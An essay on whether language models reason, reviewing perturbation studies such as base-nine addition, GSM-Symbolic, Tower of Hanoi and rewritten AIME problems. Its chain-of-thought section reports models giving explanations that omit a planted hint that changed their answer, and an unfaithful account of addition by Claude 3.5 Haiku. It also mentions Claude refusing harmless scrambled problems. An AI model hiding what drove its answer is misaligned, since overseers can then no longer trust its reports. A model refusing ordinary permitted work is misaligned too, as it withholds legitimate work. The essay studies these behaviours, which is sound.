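This is a good reply to someone who insists that prediction is all a chatbot is for, but a thing's function doesn't settle what it can do. WD-40 loosens a stiff hinge even though, on Grzankowski and colleagues' account, it isn't a lubricant, and a stopped clock doesn't tell the time even though that is its function. Similarly, a base model might be able to reason although nobody trained it to, and a model trained on reasoning problems might have learned something else. Grzankowski and colleagues claim only that the model is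 more than a next-token predictor, and their argument doesn't show that it can reason.

Neither next-token prediction nor the newer objective shows whether a model reasons. The check on 17 × 24 gives a model the same reward whether it multiplies to get 408 or recalls 408 and writes plausible steps before it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether the written steps affect the answer by cutting them short at different points and measuring how far the model's predicted answer changes. It concludes that rewarding answers alone is not enough to make the written steps matter to the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model might have recalled it or worked it out inside the network before writing anything.

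## How could one tell whether a particular model reasons?

Researchers can't tell from a model's training whether it reasons, so they have to test the model itself. A correct answer to a familiar question is weak evidence of reasoning, since a small version of Block's lookup machine could also give it. In most tests, researchers therefore change a familiar question and check whether the model still answers correctly.

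Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but performs at chance on tests that other teachers set. The tutor would begin to suspect that the student had cheated, or had memorised questions that the tutor kept reusing. Applied to language models, the inference runs as follows:

1. If a model has a capacity, it should do well on any type of task for which that capacity is enough.
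2. The model fails at a task of this type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity no longer best explains its successes.

Failing a task is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capacity if models with that capacity would often fail too. Suppose a model without the capacity would fail 90 per cent of the time. If a model with it would fail only 10 per cent of the time, a failure divides the odds that the tested model has the capacity by nine. If the test is so awkward that a capable model would fail 80 per cent of the time, a failure lowers those odds by only about a ninth.

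### Why a capable model might fail

Language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues attribute this to the way models receive text, since the word may arrive as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". They consider the mistake more like a limit of perception than of thought. Psychologists would say that the model's performance fell short of its competence. Tokens can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 spelled words almost perfectly when McCoy and colleagues tested it. Retrieving the letters and counting them in a single pass may be harder for a model than spelling the word. An examiner could test this by asking the model to write out the letters before counting them.

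People make predictable mistakes too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Some early or small language models did the same. Larger models have stumbled on altered versions of an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of his injured son, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given it even when the story said that the mother had died in the crash, or stressed that the surgeon was a man. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly. Nobody concludes from the Ark question that people cannot reason, but a person who answers "two" has not reasoned well about that question. Nor has a model reasoned well about an altered riddle when it gives the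 traditional answer.

Contamination creates the opposite problem. If the training data includes the test questions, a model can succeed without the capacity. Outsiders can rarely prove contamination because companies seldom publish their training data. Examiners can write new questions, but they have to decide how different these must be from the old ones, and there is no agreed measure of the difference. Changing the people and the situation in a story about a false belief makes a better test than changing only the names, which barely makes the test new.

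People also depend on familiar wording. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1968 finding by the psychologist Peter Wason that people often fail to apply a logical rule when a task is abstract, but succeed when the same task is about a familiar social rule. If a drop in accuracy on unfamiliar versions proved that a system couldn't reason, it would also prove that most people can't.

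An examiner also has to decide how narrowly to define the capacity. Being able to add might mean adding two-digit numbers, numbers of any length, or numbers in any base. Most people can't add two forty-digit numbers in their heads, yet we say they can add. Grzankowski and colleagues think that extreme cases are easy to judge and that the hard cases are models that make strange mistakes on some tasks but match or beat people on others. It is fairest to settle the definition before looking at the results.

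### Adding in base nine

Some of the best early tests gave models familiar tasks with changed rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked models to add numbers such as 27 and 62 in base nine, which has no digit 9. The school method still works, but one carries at nine instead of ten. Adding 7 and 2 makes nine, which base nine writes as "10", so one writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again, so the answer is 100, where base ten gives 89. The researchers also asked what a computer program would output if its language numbered positions from one instead of zero, and whether corgis are plants, supposing that corgis are reptiles and reptiles are plants.

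GPT-4 scored above 95 per cent on addition in base ten and below 20 per cent in base nine, according to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*. The researchers asked separate questions to check whether the models understood each changed rule, and GPT-4 usually answered these correctly, so it had not just misread the task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* reports that the models did substantially worse on the altered tasks whether or not they wrote out a chain of thought. They still did better than chance in most cases, which suggests that they had some of the ability the tasks required.

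The base-nine result counts heavily against GPT-4 by the working definition of reasoning. A model with a general procedure for carrying would only have to change the number at which it carries. An adult who had never used base nine would be slow and make some mistakes, but given a pencil and time would probably get most of the sums right. These experiments are now dated, since they tested models from 2023 or earlier.

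### Changing the numbers in a school problem

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested whether models could still solve familiar school problems when the details changed. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template in which the names and numbers could vary. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on them.

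Every version of a question took the same steps to solve, but scores varied. For Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scores on the best and worst of the 50 sets differed by more than 12 percentage points. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was in the upper part of the range for the new versions, which suggests that some of the originals had been in the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, the overall drop was negligible.

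Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In an invented example, Mia picks 12 pears on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, four of Tuesday's pears are bruised, and the model must say how many she picked. The answer is 27, but a model that wrongly subtracts the bruised pears gets 23. Such clauses cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent, and the models struggled even after seeing several worked examples of the same question. The researchers suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

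This conclusion depends partly on small differences. If a model can solve 90 per cent of a large pool of similar questions, its score on 100 of them will typically vary by about 3 points, depending on which questions are in the sample. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, therefore repeated the main test on 20 of the models with a more careful analysis. In simplified form, they fitted

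log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × V + c × γ + d

Here V is 1 for a new version of a question and 0 for the original, and d is the difficulty of the template. The researchers fitted the equation first without γ and then with it. γ measures the size of the numbers in the question:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

γ is about 2.26 for a question containing 12 and 15, and about 4.26 for one containing 120 and 150. The difference matters because the new versions had larger numbers on the whole than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range of the numbers did not increase significantly.

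Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. For four of those eight, the change was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers. Of the other four, a Microsoft model called Phi-2 showed no significant drop when it wrote a short program and let the computer do the sums, so its trouble seems to have been with arithmetic. Gemma 2B recovered when the worked examples listed the given quantities first. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the only explanation Długosz and colleagues found was that the models were repeating patterns from their training data.

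So the original conclusion may be right about two of the models and wrong about many of the rest. But with only 100 templates, the reanalysis could easily have missed a small, real drop. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion weights, and the reanalysis didn't include the test with irrelevant clauses, which had produced the largest drops.

That test has a different weakness. People who write questions usually mention a fact because it matters, so a sensible reader may try to use it. Suppose a plumber charges £40 an hour and spends three hours at a house, including half an hour eating lunch. One solver counts all three hours and gets £120, while another leaves out lunch and gets £100. The second solver has reasoned well from a different reading of the question. An examiner needs to check that the added clause is irrelevant before counting such answers as failures.

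Newer models are also harder to distract. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 questions in several ways. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the questions included distracting material. The stronger models also largely handled changes in format and wording.

### Puzzles that take a thousand moves

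Several of the Apple researchers behind GSM-Symbolic went on to test models that write long chains of thought. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used puzzles that can be made harder without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes

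2ⁿ − 1 moves,

which is 7 moves for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed. As *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) recounts, they also wrote much less when a puzzle was too hard for them, and the Apple researchers took the collapse as a breakdown in long-range planning.

Critics replied that the marking was at fault. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) calculates how errors compound when an examiner accepts only a perfect list of moves. Even with 99.99 per cent accuracy per token, a model would produce a perfect list of 10,000 tokens only about 37 per cent of the time. The comment objects that such calculations ignore a model's ability to recognise its limits and adapt to them. A model might, for instance, give the rule for producing the moves instead of listing them all.

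The other, more embarrassing complaint was about the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The researchers had tested versions with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution, and had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

*The Illusion of Thinking* answers that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. It also reports that when the models were given the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and for a puzzle called Checker Jumping, they still collapsed at about the same sizes.

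The reply about River Crossing is the more convincing of the two. A model that made each move correctly 99 per cent of the time would complete 11 moves about 90 per cent of the time, so the length of the solution can't explain failures on that puzzle. The same model would complete a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 127 moves, only about 28 per cent of the time. If it failed because of occasional slips, giving it the algorithm wouldn't help, since it might already have known the method. The Hanoi result is good evidence that models in mid-2025 could not carry out long procedures reliably, but weaker evidence that they had no procedure.

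### How do 2026 models do on altered problems?

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rewrote problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions in 13 ways that left the mathematics unchanged. In one version, every other line ran backward. In another, the words of two problems alternated, and the model had to solve only the first. Another added "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Where the text needed decoding, the prompt explained how to do it. The average drops in accuracy for five of the eight models were:

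| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

An examiner has to read a model's answers as well as score them. Claude, for example, mostly refused to attempt problems with scrambled symbols, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified them as attempts to get around its rules. Golikov and colleagues rightly don't treat these refusals as failures of reasoning.

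The researchers conclude that the open models' reasoning is too closely tied to ordinary formatting, but some of the results suggest a narrower problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99 per cent of the 2024 problems when the text snaked back and forth along rows, and 65 per cent when it snaked up and down columns. A model that reads tokens will have trouble following single letters down a column, however good it is at mathematics. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if it reached a limit of 32,000 tokens, and decoding the text can use up that allowance.

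The small drop for GPT-5.4 doesn't prove that it reasons, either. The problems were public and the rewriting didn't change their answers, so a model that had memorised an answer could decode the text, recognise the problem and recall the solution. GSM-Symbolic doesn't have this weakness, because new numbers require new answers.

In a further experiment, Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated mathematics problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models were less accurate on that problem than when they were given it alone, so they sometimes failed at problems they were able to solve. The researchers think the earlier working drew attention away from the current problem. In the models they examined, the middle and later layers gave about 10 to 16.5 per cent of their attention to the earlier problems, though this alone doesn't prove that attention to those problems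 caused the mistakes.

Altering a problem can still make leading models fail. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes drops in performance on rewritten olympiad problems, including versions that experts designed to exploit a problem's unstated assumptions. These are examples of changes that worked, so they don't show how often such changes work.

Strong models can also lose a lot of accuracy when a test includes false or misleading information. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models on scientific tasks that take many turns. GPT-5.6 scored 96.41 per cent on the normal tasks but lost 31.06 percentage points when a task contained an invalid premise. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored slightly lower on the normal tasks but dropped less. When the researchers tampered with the data and statistical evidence, all eight models lost between 34 and 53 points, yet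 they progressed through the tasks almost as smoothly as before. Like people answering the question about Moses, they carried on from a false starting point. Evidently, a model that is very good at working from premises can be much worse at questioning them.

### What would a solution to a new problem prove?

It is always somewhat unclear how different an altered problem is from the original. Unsolved problems in mathematics avoid part of this difficulty, because the training text can't contain a solution that nobody has found. The text may contain the techniques, but human mathematicians also learn their techniques from others. If a model reaches a correct result by combining known methods in a way that nobody had tried, it has done much of what we normally mean by reasoning.

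A system is very unlikely to produce a long correct proof by luck. If a proof takes 50 steps and each step has ten plausible options, there are 10⁵⁰ possible proofs. A billion random attempts would have almost no chance of finding a correct one, even if a great many were correct. A system that succeeds must therefore have some way of telling good steps from bad. That could be a general procedure inside the model or a separate program that rejects the model's bad guesses. In the second case, the credit for reasoning may belong to the combined system rather than to the model alone.

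A proof also has to be correct, and models can write convincing mathematics that contains a mistake. A formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, avoids this problem because a program checks that every step follows from the previous ones. The check works equally well for proofs by machines and by people. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem, which the program doesn't check. A manuscript without a formal proof is much weaker evidence until specialists have gone through it.

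We also can't judge how reliable a model is from its success on one open problem. If a company tries its model on a thousand problems and publishes only the ten it solved, readers don't see the 990 failures. One genuine success is still enough to show that the model can sometimes reason, but anyone deciding whether to trust its next proof needs to know how often it fails.

### Does a chain of thought show how the model got its answer?

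Floridi and colleagues argue that a chain of thought imitates reasoning rather than recording it. They say that asking a model to think step by step makes it produce text in the form people use to set out their reasoning, and that this form often accompanies correct answers in the training data. They may be right about where the form comes from, but imitated steps can still help a model reach the correct answer, just as a pupil who copies the layout of long multiplication from a textbook can use it to get the right product.

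An examiner can test whether a model's written steps affect its answer by changing one of them. Suppose a model is adding 340 and 68 to work out 17 × 24. If the examiner changes 340 to 350 and the model then answers 418, it used the changed number. If it still answers 408, it may have ignored the written steps, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. Golikov and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that altered models' chains of thought in this way and found that the changes could disrupt the models' reasoning, so in those cases, at least, the written steps affected what followed.

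A chain of thought is better evidence of reasoning on problems that a model can't solve in a single pass, because the steps are most likely to matter there. If the model gets 5 per cent of a set of problems right when it answers immediately and 95 per cent when it writes out its working, the working must be contributing something. If it gets 95 per cent right either way, the steps may only justify an answer it already had.

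Even when the steps in a chain of thought contribute to an answer, they may leave out something else that influenced it. Researchers can test for this by planting a hint. Suppose a model normally answers A to a multiple-choice question, but switches to C when the prompt includes a note that a professor favours C. If its chain of thought gives factual reasons for C and never mentions the professor, it has omitted what changed the answer. If a hint changes the model's answer on 50 questions and its chains of thought mention the hint on ten of them, they are faithful 20 per cent of the time by this measure. The other 40 might contain logical arguments, but those arguments didn't determine the model's answer.

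Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a similarly unfaithful explanation when it described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. Its internal computation contained intermediate results, but not the ones in its explanation. So neither an unfaithful explanation nor a faithful-looking one shows whether a model reasoned.

These limits affect studies that compare how models and people think. Kargupta and colleagues analysed about 170,000 written traces from 17 models and 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. The models tended to work forward from the given facts, while the people more often broke a goal into parts and monitored their own progress. The researchers conclude that models and people reason in structurally different ways. But the study compared what models write with what people say, and neither is a full record of the process behind it.

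One of their findings doesn't depend on whether the traces are faithful. Prompting models to follow the structure of successful traces improved performance on complex problems by up to 60 per cent. The models' weights had not changed, so the models already had a competence that their ordinary performance didn't show. This is a good reason not to treat a model's first attempt as the limit of what it can do.

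### Stricter definitions of reasoning

Other definitions of reasoning are close to the working definition. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* says that reasoning often takes several steps of inference and is typically thought to require abstraction, so that someone who can reason about addition can solve any addition problem, not just 23 + 37. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process that uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. Under all three definitions, GPT-4's trouble with base nine is evidence that it does not reason, and a correct solution to an open problem is evidence that the model that found it does.

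Some people require more. Two cases from earlier experiments show how the verdict can change:

| What the definition requires | The transformer that adds on a clock | Claude 3.5 Haiku getting from Dallas to Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that lead to the answer and work on new cases | Reasons | Reasons, though it also uses a shortcut |
| A grasp of meaning and truth | Does not reason | Disputed |
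| Checking for contradictions | Does not reason | No evidence either way |
| Giving up a conclusion when a step turns out to be wrong | Does not reason | No evidence either way |

Floridi and colleagues hold the second view. They draw on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it, and argue that language models only do the first. A model can suggest that a flat battery stopped the car, but it doesn't test the battery. They say that connecting the model to a system that can test the battery only proves their point, because the model needed the help.

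This verdict concerns the model's contact with the world, not its answers, so no result on altered problems could change it. That makes it poorly suited to judging whether a model can follow an argument. A detective who works out from a witness's notes that only one suspect could have had the key has reasoned before checking anything. Mathematical proofs need no contact with the world. Requiring contact with the world is more plausible for diagnosis and science, where an untested explanation is only a guess. But a doctor who sends blood to a laboratory also relies on outside help, and we don't usually say that the laboratory did all the reasoning.

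Consistency is easier to test. Kargupta and colleagues include logical coherence among the properties valid reasoning must have. In their example, a child building a Lego spaceship shouldn't believe both that the design is stable and that it will collapse. If reasoning also requires looking for such conflicts, the 2026 results with false premises become much more important. GPT-5.6 would then count as reasoning on most ordinary scientific tasks but not on many of those with an invalid premise, even if each step it took was correct. By the same standard, people who answer "two" to the question about Moses aren't reasoning. Treating checking as something that systems do well or badly makes more sense than making it a condition for reasoning.

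Many philosophers think that a reasoner must also respond to norms, the standards that make an inference good or bad. On this view, a reasoner has to draw a conclusion because it follows from the premises, not just reach one that does, and should withdraw it on learning that it doesn't follow. A pocket calculator fails this requirement, since telling it that its method is wrong doesn't change its answer. At some point, though, a reasoner has to follow a rule without first stating another rule for how to apply it, because otherwise it would need a further rule for each one, without end.

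An examiner could still test whether a model's behaviour is responsive to logic. When someone points out a real mistake in its proof, the model should find the faulty step, repair it and change whatever depended on it. When someone claims that a correct step is wrong, the model should keep the step and explain why. A model that changes the step in both cases is responding to the objection rather than the logic. Testing only real mistakes would not reveal this, because a model that always agreed with its critics would get a perfect score.
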